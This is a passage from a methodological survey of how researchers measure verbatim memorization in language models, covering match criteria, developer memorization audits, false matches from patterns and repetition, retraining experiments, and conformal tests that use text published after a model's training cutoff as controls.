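| Longest unbroken run in common | 47 of 50 |
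| Longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L), which allows gaps | 49 of 50 |
| Edit distance | 2 edits, or 4% |

Stoehr and colleagues count the tokens before the first error. They put passages with a count of 50 in the memorized group and those with 0 to 10 in the non-memorized group, so the output with the missing comma would be classed as non-memorized. They leave out the 586 of their 13,450 passages that fall in between. This makes the contrast between the groups clearer but excludes cases that are hard to classify.

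Measures that tolerate errors give even ordinary text a score above zero. *Apertus* reports a baseline ROUGE-L of about 0.18, comparable to the score for unrelated books from Project Gutenberg, and the Apertus models stayed at that level on the test passages. A researcher needs to know the baseline to interpret a ROUGE-L score, and still has to choose a threshold.

Approximate matching rules also make probabilities harder to compute. With one exact target, a single forward pass gives the probability of generating it. Cooper and colleagues point out that the total probability of all near-copies can't be computed this way because there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, replacing one token in a 50-token suffix already gives about 1.6 million variants.

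### What to store

Most of what the run produced is lost if only the memorized or non-memorized label is kept, so it makes sense to save more. Haviv and colleagues save the rank and probability of the token the model finally predicts, measured at every layer. Li and colleagues save the probabilities and hidden states of the generated tokens and average them across tokens when there are several.

For both matches and non-matches, the stored probability is that of the model's own output. In a non-match, the output is a different word from the target, so the target's probability is missing. Storing the target's rank as well would distinguish a near miss, where the target came second, from a case where the model ranked it in the thousands.

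The way of combining tokens matters too. Take an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, while the generation probability, their product, is 0.09. Stoehr and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood per token,

NLL = −(1/m) × [log P(s₁ | p) + … + log P(sₘ | p, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)]

for a target of m tokens. It allows a fair comparison between targets of different lengths, and the generation probability can be recovered from it as exp(−m × NLL). An NLL of 0.1 over 50 tokens, for instance, corresponds to a generation probability of about 0.7%.

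Hidden states take more space but are still practical to store. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so storing every layer's hidden state at one token position takes about half a megabyte per prompt at 32-bit precision.

### The developers' own tests

Meta and Google can test their models against the actual training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test in which Meta sampled sequences that occur at different frequencies in the training data, prompted the model, and counted how many outputs contained the true continuation word for word. The averages are weighted by how common each kind of text is in the data:

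| Model | English, 50 tokens | All text, 50 tokens | All text, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.11% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 0.55% | 3.56% |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.13% | 1.03% | 3.91% |

Meta calls the Llama 3 rates "roughly on par" with Llama 2, though they are about 30% higher at both comparable sizes. The rate is also higher for 1,000 tokens than for 50, even though a longer target is harder to reproduce without error. This may be because Meta lengthened the prompts along with the targets, and longer prompts generally bring out more memorized text. Text that recurs in blocks of 1,000 tokens may also be unusually repetitive or heavily copied.

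These seem to be the latest such figures for a Llama model. Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of its public documentation. The OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, found a model card and a web page for Llama 4 but no preprint. The developer site that hosts Meta's *Llama 4* page lists no newer Llama, and the later models there are called Muse.

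The Gemma 3 report is the newest Gemma report that includes a memorization test. Google DeepMind sampled passages from across the training data and gave the models 50 tokens of each. A passage counts as exactly memorized if the model's next 50 tokens all match the passage, and as approximately memorized if they match to within an edit distance of 10%. If the distance is measured in tokens, that allows up to five edits.

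The gap between the exact and approximate rules varies widely across Gemma generations. *Gemma* (2024) reports that the approximate rule caught roughly 50% more text than the exact one. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a much smaller increase, and none for some data sources. For Gemma 3, the increase was about 24-fold on average. Gemma 3's overall rates are much lower than its predecessors' under both rules, but an exact-match test would count as memorized only about one in 25 of the passages that the approximate rule catches. Comparing Gemma 1 with Gemma 3 by exact matches alone would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

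Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate. It says only that the developers filtered the training data partly to reduce "the risk of recitation".

Mistral does not appear to have published a test like this. The Gemma 3 report lists earlier audits of Google's and Meta's models but none of Mistral's, though the list dates from March 2025 and may be incomplete. For Mistral 7B, readers have to rely on outside tests, such as the one by Li and colleagues.

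### How large the groups turn out to be

Haviv and colleagues obtained these groups from their 814 idioms:

| Model | Released | Memorized group | Non-memorized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 2018 | 230 (28.3%) | 584 (71.7%) |
| BERT large | 2018 | 305 (37.5%) | 509 (62.5%) |
| GPT-2 medium | 2019 | 364 (44.7%) | 450 (55.3%) |
| GPT-2 large | 2019 | 392 (48.2%) | 422 (51.8%) |

The larger model of each pair matched more idioms. The comparison between BERT and GPT-2 is harder to interpret, because the models differ in size, training and prompt format. If anything, the format should favour BERT, since the period after the mask shows that the missing word ends the sentence.

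Li and colleagues instead report average accuracies across their datasets. Gemma 7B, from 2024, had the highest, at 0.564, while LLaMA-2 7B, from 2023, reached only 0.347. These averages combine idioms with facts, and prompts with and without preceding examples, so they are not comparable with the idiom rates for GPT-2. The gap between Gemma and LLaMA-2 also complicates comparisons of their memorized groups, because Gemma's probably includes many harder items that LLaMA-2 failed to complete. Comparing the two models only on items that both completed would avoid this problem.

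All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but more recent figures exist for corpus passages. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* tested OLMo 3, released in late 2025, with ten generations for each of about 1,000 prompts. The model reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 1.28% of generations, and at least once in ten attempts for 1.8% of prompts. For Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, the figures were 2.15% and 3.1%. These rates are far below those for idioms mainly because the passages are ordinary text and the targets are 50 tokens long, so they are not evidence that newer models have memorized fewer idioms.

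Corpus tests therefore tend to produce very unequal groups. Stoehr and colleagues got 442 memorized and 12,422 non-memorized passages for GPT-Neo 125M. A classifier that labeled every passage non-memorized would be right 97% of the time without learning anything about memorization. The same strategy would be right only 55% of the time on the GPT-2 medium idioms.

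## Correct completions the model could have worked out

Some prompts are in a memorized group only because the model worked out the target rather than recalling it. If the prompt largely determines the target, a competent model can produce the target correctly every time, even when it is dozens of tokens long.

### Four ways to match without recall

The clearest cases are counting sequences and repetitive text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues list passages from the Pile that Pythia models completed exactly. One is the whole numbers from 181 to 202. Another comes from an index of Turkish football seasons, where each entry repeats the previous one with the year increased by one. Once the prompt contains an entry or two, a model can produce the rest by continuing the pattern.

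A target can also repeat text that is already in the prompt. One web page starts with "Presentation on theme", followed by a slide show's title, the presenter's name and a date. The target is "Presentation transcript" followed by the same title, name and date, so a model that has learned the site's layout can produce it by copying. Cooper and colleagues ran a large version of their "Repeat after me" test on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, using 50-token openings of Wikipedia entries. The model reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 from after its training cutoff.

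The copied text can be harder to spot when a program writes the prompt. Some researchers search automatically for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and treat success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found a prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt looks like gibberish, but it contains "worst", "go do" and "possible scenario", all of which are in the remark.

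Common phrases are a less clear-cut case. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model has memorized a particular letter, using a prompt that ends with "please do not hesitate to". The model will probably continue with "contact me", which appears in a great many letters in its training data. The match correctly labels the phrase as memorized, but it is almost no evidence that the model memorized the letter.

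Finally, words in the prompt can suggest the answer by association. "The doctor listened to her heart with a" leads to "stethoscope" even if the model has never seen the sentence. The similarity filter for idioms and the removal of helpful names from LAMA are meant to prevent this kind of match.

### Retraining without the target text

Removing a text from the training data and retraining the model is one way to test whether a match depended on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained GPT-2-architecture models of about 350 million, 774 million, 1.6 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the 50-token sequences whose last 25 tokens it reproduced exactly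 under greedy decoding. The smallest model matched 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.

They removed these sequences from the data and retrained each model from scratch. The mildest rule deleted a 50-token stretch of the data only if it was identical to a matched sequence. The stricter rules deleted any stretch that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with such a sequence.

| Removal rule | Training tokens kept | Matched sequences still completed |
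|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens identical | 99.95% | Up to about 40% |
| Any shared run of 5 tokens | 69% | About 1% |

The shares were fairly stable across the four model sizes, and the two intermediate rules gave results in between.

The surviving sequences suggest that the 40% does not mean a large part of a memorized group consists of false matches. One sequence has the heading "Instructional Supports and Resources" followed by a standard definition of dyslexia. The mild rule deletes the definition where it follows that heading, but leaves it on any page that quotes it under another heading. A model that completes the sequence after retraining has probably recalled the definition from one of those pages. This is still verbatim recall, since the model produces the wording because it saw it. The match would mislead only someone who took it as proof that those exact 50 tokens were in the data.

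The sequences left after applying the five-token rule are closer to real false matches. They include more simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To check this shift, Liu and colleagues tested whether the original GPT-2 XL and a model trained on a separate part of the same web dataset could complete the remaining sequences. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each one continued a pattern. All three checks suggested that patterns were more common among the sequences left after stricter removal. The first two checks are weaker evidence than the third, because those models may also have trained on copies of a popular text.

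The 1% figure may underestimate how many matches need no recall. The five-token rule removed nearly a third of the training data, including text that might have taught the model the relevant patterns. To remove the sequence "181 182 183 184 185", for instance, it deletes every other stretch that contains the same five tokens in a row. Some matches that a normally trained model could reach by generalisation may therefore have disappeared along with the recalled ones.

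### The near-duplicate objection

Cooper and colleagues object that the model had effectively seen the removed sequences, because near-duplicates stayed in the training data. They count a text as part of the training data if anything within a chosen distance of it is there, so a copy with one changed comma is enough. They also think the experiment does not justify concluding that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization.

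The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests (Percy Liang is an author of both papers). Liu and colleagues searched the original data for texts within an edit distance of 20 of some randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. They report no survivors that did more than reconstruct similar texts or continue recognisable patterns. They mainly criticise the common practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens.

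They support that criticism with a second experiment. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on damaged copies of recent texts, including part of a news article and a blog post. In one version they replaced tokens at random, so the copies shared no long run of tokens with the original. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could complete a text verbatim after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. The copies clearly contained the information in the text, but a search for long shared runs would have found none of them.

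The retraining experiment shows that a model can match a target even when the exact sequence is missing from its data, but not that it can produce a long, irregular text without having trained on anything close to it. The objection is convincing for survivors with near-duplicates, which can't serve as examples of unseen text. Liu and colleagues checked only a few survivors because of the cost, so it's unknown how many have near-duplicates. The objection matters least for the patterns, which a model could continue even without near-duplicates in its data.

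If a labeller searches the training corpus and doesn't find a target, the match isn't necessarily false. The search has to allow for small differences.

### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

If the corpus is open, a researcher can also sort the memorized group by how each match probably came about. Prashanth and colleagues did this for the passages that Pythia models completed exactly. They use three categories:

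- **Recitation**: the corpus contains more than five copies of the text. Typical examples are Bible verses, software licences and website boilerplate.
- **Reconstruction**: the text has at most five copies and follows a repeating or counting template.
- **Recollection**: everything else, meaning rare text that fits neither template.

The cutoff of five is based on how well the models predicted the text. Among rare passages, the models predicted the memorized ones much better than the others. This gap was widest at six copies and nearly vanished for heavily copied text.

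The template check looks for a repeating cycle. For example, the program splits "28-63, 28-64, 28-65" into numbers and separators and finds a cycle of four items. The first is always 28, the second is always a hyphen, the third goes up by one each time and the fourth is always a comma. The sequence counts as a template because every position either stays constant or changes by a fixed step. The program converts hexadecimal numbers to decimal, then tries each cycle length up to half the length of the sequence.

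The proportions for five of the model sizes were:

| Pythia model | Matched passages | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 411,448 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 1B | 1,032,872 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 2.8B | 1,355,216 | 84.2% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,680,296 | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,871,216 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

The percentages in the last row follow from the paper's counts. The paper gives 84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34% for the 12B model, which do not match those counts. Prashanth and colleagues report a sudden increase in the share of reconstruction late in this model's training, and suggest that it had learned to generalise more complex templates. With the corrected percentages, the share falls slightly, from 3.0% to 2.9%.

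Between the smallest and the largest model, the number of reconstructed passages less than doubled, while the number of recited passages grew about fourfold and the number of recollected passages more than thirteenfold. This would be expected if reconstruction needs little storage, since a 70-million-parameter model can already count and a larger one would improve little on it.

An unpredictable prompt was also associated with a higher chance of a match for recitation and recollection, but not for reconstruction. This is probably because an unusual prompt tends to precede only one continuation and can act as an index to it, whereas a predictable prompt may begin a template.

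The small share of reconstruction probably understates how many matches the models could have worked out. A template with more than five copies counts as recitation, because the number of copies takes priority. The check also misses templates with any irregularity. One code passage defines a series of constants whose names and values both go up by one, yet it counts as recollection. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that most of the recollected code consists of patterns like this.

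### Testing the categories against attention weights

Sorting by copies and templates relies on properties of the text, so it does not show that the model handles the categories differently. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) looked for such a difference in the attention weights of three Pythia models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. At each layer, a transformer computes how much weight every token gives to itself and each earlier token. For a 64-token passage, these weights form a 64-by-64 grid. If the second half of a passage repeats the first, the grid contains a diagonal line, because each repeated token gives high weight to its earlier counterpart.

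Such a grid resembles an image, so Dentan and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, to predict a passage's category from its grids. They combined each layer's grids into one and, for each category, used 4,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing. A classifier should be able to distinguish two categories that involve different processes in the model, so if it keeps confusing them, the boundary between them may not correspond to anything in the attention weights.

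They scored each set of categories by the lowest F1 among its categories. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of passages assigned to a category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's passages that the classifier finds). The set containing non-memorized text and the three older categories scored 64.7%, the F1 for recollection. The classifiers correctly labelled only about two-thirds of the recollected passages and mislabelled most of the others as reconstruction or recitation.

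Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 ways of dividing the passages, and the best had three categories:

- **Non-memorized**: the model does not reproduce the target exactly.
- **Guess**: the model reproduces the target, and either the passage follows a repeating or counting template or the prompt and target have a ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3 score of at least 0.5.
- **Recall**: the model reproduces the target, and neither condition for a guess holds.

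ROUGE scores measure the overlap between two texts, ROUGE-L by their longest common subsequence and ROUGE-3 by the runs of three words that both contain. In the version that Dentan and colleagues use, ROUGE-L is

2 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (words in the prompt + words in the target)

A prompt and a target of 20 words each reach 0.5 if they share ten words in the same order. Raising both thresholds to 0.6 changed the lowest F1 by less than half a percentage point, but lowering them to 0.1 reduced it by about 14 points.

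With these categories, the lowest F1 was 89.0%. This is not directly comparable with the older set's 64.7%, because three categories are easier to distinguish than four. On a scale where random guessing scores zero, the older set scores about 53% and the new one about 84%. This improvement comes mainly from no longer separating text with many copies from text with few, and the ROUGE conditions contribute little. When Dentan and colleagues kept the old template rule and merged recitation with recollection, the lowest F1 was 87.7%, and the average over the categories was slightly higher than with the new rule (90.7% against 89.9%).

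Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a distinct form of memorization, and that the number of copies affects whether a model memorizes a text but not how it does so. The first claim is well supported, at least for attention, but the second goes further than their results. Classifiers that had to distinguish non-memorized passages, recited passages and all other matches reached a lowest F1 of 80.8%, so attention weights do vary somewhat with the number of copies, perhaps because heavily copied texts are different kinds of text from rare ones.

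The classifiers also gave an indication of where in the network the categories differ. Dentan and colleagues worked out which attention weights pushed a classifier towards the right category and away from the others. In Pythia 12B, which they describe as having 36 layers:

- Guesses stood out in the lower layers, most of all in layer 6, with diagonal lines that link tokens to earlier, similar parts of the passage.
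- Recalled passages stood out in the top layers, most of all in the last, where each token gave weight to the few tokens just before it.
- Non-memorized passages stood out in the middle layers.

This fits the idea that a guess draws on visible repetition, which a model can detect early. It may also explain why Stoehr and colleagues earlier linked memorization in GPT-Neo 125M to an attention head in the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in that study were code, which is often repetitive. However, the evidence is indirect because it shows which weights were useful to a classifier, and Dentan and colleagues did not switch those weights off to see whether the completions changed. They cite Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced verbatim memorization by deactivating attention blocks in the highest layers, but leave testing this separately on guesses and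 recalled passages to future work. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, and covers only one family of models.

A bigger problem for labelling is that "guess" can include text the model must partly recall. Prashanth and colleagues class as recitation a biblical list that includes "from the tribe of Simeon 12,000, from the tribe of Levi 12,000". Its two halves share nearly all their words, so the ROUGE rule would label it a guess. But an exact match requires the model to name Issachar, Zebulun and Joseph in the right order, which it can't work out from the prompt. In general, an overlap of 0.5 can leave half of a target's words unexplained, while an exact match requires all of them.

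### What a labeller can filter out first

Several of these checks need only the texts, so they can be done before running any model. The template check is the simplest and suits passages from a corpus. It should cover the prompt and target together, since a pattern often becomes visible only across both. For code, the check should be looser and ignore small irregularities.

The second check is for overlap between the target and everything the model sees before it, including any worked examples. ROUGE works well for long targets but poorly for single words. For "take it or leave it", with the final "it" as the target, ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, so the rule would not filter out the idiom even though the answer is in the prompt. A better check for one-word targets is whether the word, or an inflected form of it, occurs in the prompt. For names, the check should include parts of the name.

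A labeller can find common phrases with corpus counts like those suggested for idioms. If "contact" usually follows "hesitate to", a match on that word is little evidence that the model has memorized a particular letter. If the question is whether the model memorized one particular document, the labeller should also search for near-copies of the passage elsewhere, because the model may have learned the wording from those.

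Completions the model could guess from word associations are the hardest to filter out without running a model. Word vectors catch pairs such as "doctor" and "stethoscope", but not an answer that only the whole sentence suggests. Estimating how many of these guessable completions remain requires a comparison with text the model never saw.

Tagging the texts these checks pick out is usually better than deleting them. The list of tribes would fail the overlap check, and a researcher who deleted it would lose a real case of recall. With tags, the researcher can compare the memorized and non-memorized groups with and without the tagged texts to see whether a finding depends on them.

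## Measuring false matches with text the model never saw

Filtering the prompts reduces false matches but doesn't show how many remain. To measure that, Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on control text, which resembles the tested text in source, format and length but was not in the training data. The model can't have memorized this text, so any match must come from something else, such as grammar, repetition or general knowledge. If these produce matches equally often in the training text, the match rate on controls is also the rate of false matches there.

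### Wikipedia before and after the cutoff

OLMo 2 32B suits this comparison because its training data is public and has a cutoff of December 2023. Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the cutoff, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the base model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or the next 50.

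| Target length | Training passages matched | False-match floor | Floor as a share of the training match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is (m + 1)/(N + 1), where m is the number of matches among N controls. It is slightly higher than the plain match rate, m/N, which was 1.82% for 10 tokens and 0.02% (a single passage) for 50 tokens.

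The controls suggest that about a quarter of the 377 10-token matches would have occurred without memorization, but they can't identify which ones. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed all 377 to memorization. In terms of the causal definition by Lesci and colleagues, the controls estimate, on average, what the model would have done without training on the passages.

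Short overlaps with training data are common in human writing too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* looked up everyday sentences that do not appear in full in the training data of three models. The longest run each sentence shared with that data still averaged about 7 tokens.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That figure counts every run of five or more words that an output shares with the book, whereas Cooper gives the usual minimum for claiming extraction as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, and with 100 outputs per excerpt, the model wrote roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. A phrase such as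 "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by chance in that much text about the same events. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but without controls it is impossible to tell how much of the 85–90% is extraction.

Controls have to match the tested text and go through the same procedure on the same model. The researchers who proposed searching automatically for short prompts used random token strings and recent news sentences as controls, but ran them only on Pythia models. Their main results came from other models and concerned famous quotations. The procedure never succeeded on their controls, but it later succeeded on Jalen Brunson's remark with Llama 2 13B.

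### Turning the comparison into a test

Earlier studies mostly used controls as an informal check. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls them negative controls and treats any sign of extraction on them as evidence that the procedure produces false positives. Cooper and colleagues go further and use the controls to set a threshold for individual texts:

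1. Fix the model, the way of choosing prompts and the decoding method, and collect N controls.
2. Choose an error rate α, the highest acceptable chance of calling an unseen text memorized.
3. Compute the generation probability of each control's target and rank these scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply α by N + 1 and round down to get K. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score.
5. Score the text in question the same way. If its score is above the threshold, call it memorized. Otherwise, make no claim.

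The result can also take the form of a p-value for the text s:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The text passes if p(s) is at most α. With 999 controls and an error rate α of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If four controls score at least as high as the text, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and it passes. If the text ties with the tenth-highest control, at least ten controls score at least as high as the text, so its p-value is at least 1.1% and it fails.

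This is a conformal test, which relies only on ranks. If the text was not in the training data and resembles the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten, whatever the distribution of scores. The number of controls determines the lowest usable error rate. With 999 controls, that rate is 0.1%, because even a text that outscores every control has a p-value of 1/1,000.

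Greedy matching has no adjustable threshold because each text scores either 1 (match) or 0 (no match). In the 10-token experiment, 91 of the 5,000 controls scored 1. At an error rate of 1%, K is 50, so a text must score above the 50th-highest control score to pass. That score is 1, the maximum, so nothing passes. At 2%, K is 100 and the 100th-highest control score is 0, so every match passes. A researcher can accept all the matches, with a floor of 1.84%, or none of them, but can't select the stronger ones.

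Generation probabilities do allow such a choice. Cooper and colleagues computed them for sampling restricted to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. At an error rate of 0.1%, the results were:

| Target length | Threshold | Training passages above it | After subtracting the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.16% | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.74% | 2.64% |

The longer targets produced far fewer greedy matches but stronger evidence of memorization. Suppose a model gives each token a probability of 0.99 in a memorized passage and 0.8 in a predictable but unseen one. The memorized passage is then about 8 times as probable as the unseen one over 10 tokens and about 42,000 times as probable over 50, which makes the two much easier to distinguish. The test found nearly four times as many memorized 50-token targets as greedy matching did, although its error rate was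 slightly higher than the greedy floor.

Controls also help in comparing models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, so a higher match rate doesn't by itself show that it has memorized more. In a separate run that sampled from the whole vocabulary, the rates under the stricter setting, after subtracting the error, were 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 3.68% for the 13-billion one and 3.70% for the 32-billion one. At an error rate of about 1%, they were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Larger models therefore did memorize more of these passages, although the rates for the two largest were nearly the same under the stricter setting.

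The error rate applies to each text separately. A researcher who tested 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% should expect to wrongly label about five of them as memorized. For a list of 814 idioms, a researcher would need 16,279 controls to keep the chance of one or more such errors below 5% under the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. A text that fails the test may still be stored in the model.

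### A novel and its successor

The same idea works for a single book, with a newer book by the same author as the control. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with books published after its cutoff. They scored overlapping 50-token stretches throughout each book, giving the model the preceding 50 tokens each time. After removing quotations from older sources, they set the threshold for each pair at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

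For Llama 3.1 70B, the passages above the threshold covered these shares of each training book:

| Training book | Control | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share above 100,000 × threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
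| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One passage | – |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 per token. Llama never predicted any 50 tokens of *The Secret of Secrets* that well, except in the book's quotations.

A passage can count as memorized in this sense even if no user could realistically obtain it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. To appear within 100,000 attempts with the same confidence, a passage needs a probability of about 1 in 33,000. Such passages cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. So over half of the novel counts as memorized but can't practically be obtained by sampling from the model. Cooper and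 colleagues therefore propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that meets the threshold and can also be reproduced within a realistic number of attempts.

These thresholds have no error rate because each is the maximum from one control book rather than a rank in a random sample. The older book might also contain more formulaic passages than the newer one. That is unlikely to explain most of the result, because raising the threshold 100,000-fold removes only a modest part of each book (last column). *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, yet its scores look almost the same as its control's, so the method doesn't find memorization in every book the model trained on.

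### When controls are contaminated or missing

Text published after the cutoff can still contain older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has very probably memorized. If the threshold is based on the single highest score, one such quotation could raise it enough to hide nearly all the memorization in *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues used the AI model Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and had a person check each passage before removing it.

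Of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of these were at the top of the ranking. Removing all 12 raised the estimated share of memorized training passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest possible error rate, 0.02%. The only control that matched a 50-token target under greedy decoding was also one of these 12. None of the other 4,988 matched, which is compatible with an actual false-match rate of up to about 0.06%.

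Contamination raises the threshold, which makes the test too strict. (Near-duplicates are also Cooper and colleagues' objection to the retraining experiment.) If the controls are poorly matched and harder to predict than the tested text, the threshold is too low, and more false matches pass than the stated error rate allows.

Some texts have no matching control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, since there will be no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. Tang poems have the same problem, as do old idioms, because any phrase familiar enough to count as an idiom is almost certainly in the training data. Cooper and colleagues advise using a looser control, such as other recent mysteries or general English prose, and saying so when reporting the result. For Tang poems, a researcher could use new poems in the same classical forms. These would show how often a model can predict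 the missing character from rhyme and parallel lines alone, although their vocabulary would differ from that of Tang verse and they might quote it.

Another option is to test the same text on a comparable model that wasn't trained on it. The *Hubble* suite contains eight main models, covering every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that data, a "standard" one and a "perturbed" one with extra texts inserted. If a standard model completes an inserted text, the match is false, as long as the text doesn't also occur elsewhere in the data. Each text serves as its own control, which is a closer match than any other text could be. This method would work well for newly invented idioms, but applying it to LLaMA, Mistral or Gemma would require training comparable models from scratch.

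### Repetition in the training data

If the corpus is searchable, a researcher can also check whether the match rate is higher for texts that occur more often in it. Repeating a text should make the model more likely to recall it, but should not affect a completion that relies only on general patterns.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* includes such a comparison, using ten sampled continuations per prompt. The researchers counted how often each full 100-token sequence (prompt plus target) occurs in the training data. The table gives the share of continuations that reproduced the 50-token target, with the number of prompts in brackets.

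| Occurrences in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% (938) | 0.2% (86) |
| 2–9 | 1.1% (36) | 0.9% (703) |
| 10 or more | 48.5% (26) | 2.8% (211) |

Comma's jump to 48.5% is based on only 26 prompts, and the ten continuations of each prompt are far from independent. When Comma reproduced a target at all, it did so in about seven of the ten attempts on average. The margin of error is therefore roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The difference from 0.9% is still far too large to be chance, and these 26 prompts account for more than half of all Comma's matches.

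A sequence that occurs once in the dataset may have come up several times in training, so "seen once" would be a misleading name for the first row. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 464 billion, so it went through the data a little over four times on average.

The rise is much smaller for OLMo 3. Its training data is more than ten times larger, so ten copies make up a smaller fraction of it. The bottom row also has no upper limit on the number of copies, so the typical number may differ between the models.

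Repetition is weaker evidence of memorization than a comparison with control text because heavily copied text is often easier to predict. Much of it consists of licences, code and page templates, some of which a model might complete from their format alone. A fairer comparison would use texts of the same kind that differ only in their number of copies. Control text would still be needed to show how many matches occur without any copies in the training data.

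### One-word targets

Cooper and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with every target length from 1 to 50 tokens. With one-token targets, OLMo 2 matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls, so the match rate without training on the passages was almost nine-tenths of the rate with it. The gap was widest, at about 10 percentage points, with targets of around three tokens, but OLMo 2 still matched about 22% of the controls at that length.

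Using probabilities instead of greedy matches helps little. In the earlier example, each token has a probability of 0.99 in memorized text and 0.8 in predictable unseen text, so a memorized one-token target is only 1.24 times as probable as an unseen one. At an error rate of 0.1%, only about 0.5% of the training passages scored above the threshold for one-token targets. Removing contaminated controls isn't feasible for one-token targets either, because almost every prompt followed by one more token contains wording that appears in older text.

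The 58% doesn't apply to idioms, because Haviv and colleagues chose idioms whose last word is hard to guess, while the next token in a random Wikipedia passage is often "of", "the" or the end of a word that has already begun. Still, it shows that a one-word match is weak evidence by itself. Most of the evidence has to come from the choice of prompts, which researchers can test with controls. For example, they could take sentences written after the model's cutoff, cut them to the length of idioms, apply the same filters and remove the last word. If a model completed 10% of these and 48% of the idioms, guessing at the control rate would account for about a fifth of its idiom matches. Researchers could then use this measured rate instead of assuming one, although ordinary sentences are only roughly comparable to fixed phrases.

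One-word targets can work better when the possible answers are very varied. In one test in *OWL* (2025), models fill in a character's name missing from a book passage. They did well on famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but scored close to zero on less prominent ones. The low scores suggest that models can't usually guess the name from the passage alone, so the less prominent books serve as a rough control. But a correct name still doesn't prove verbatim recall, since a model that recognises the Mad Hatter can answer "Alice" without having stored the sentence.

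If an open model completes idioms that are common in its training data much more often than rare ones, that is further evidence of recall. The idioms compared should end in words that are about equally common in English, because frequent words are easier to guess.

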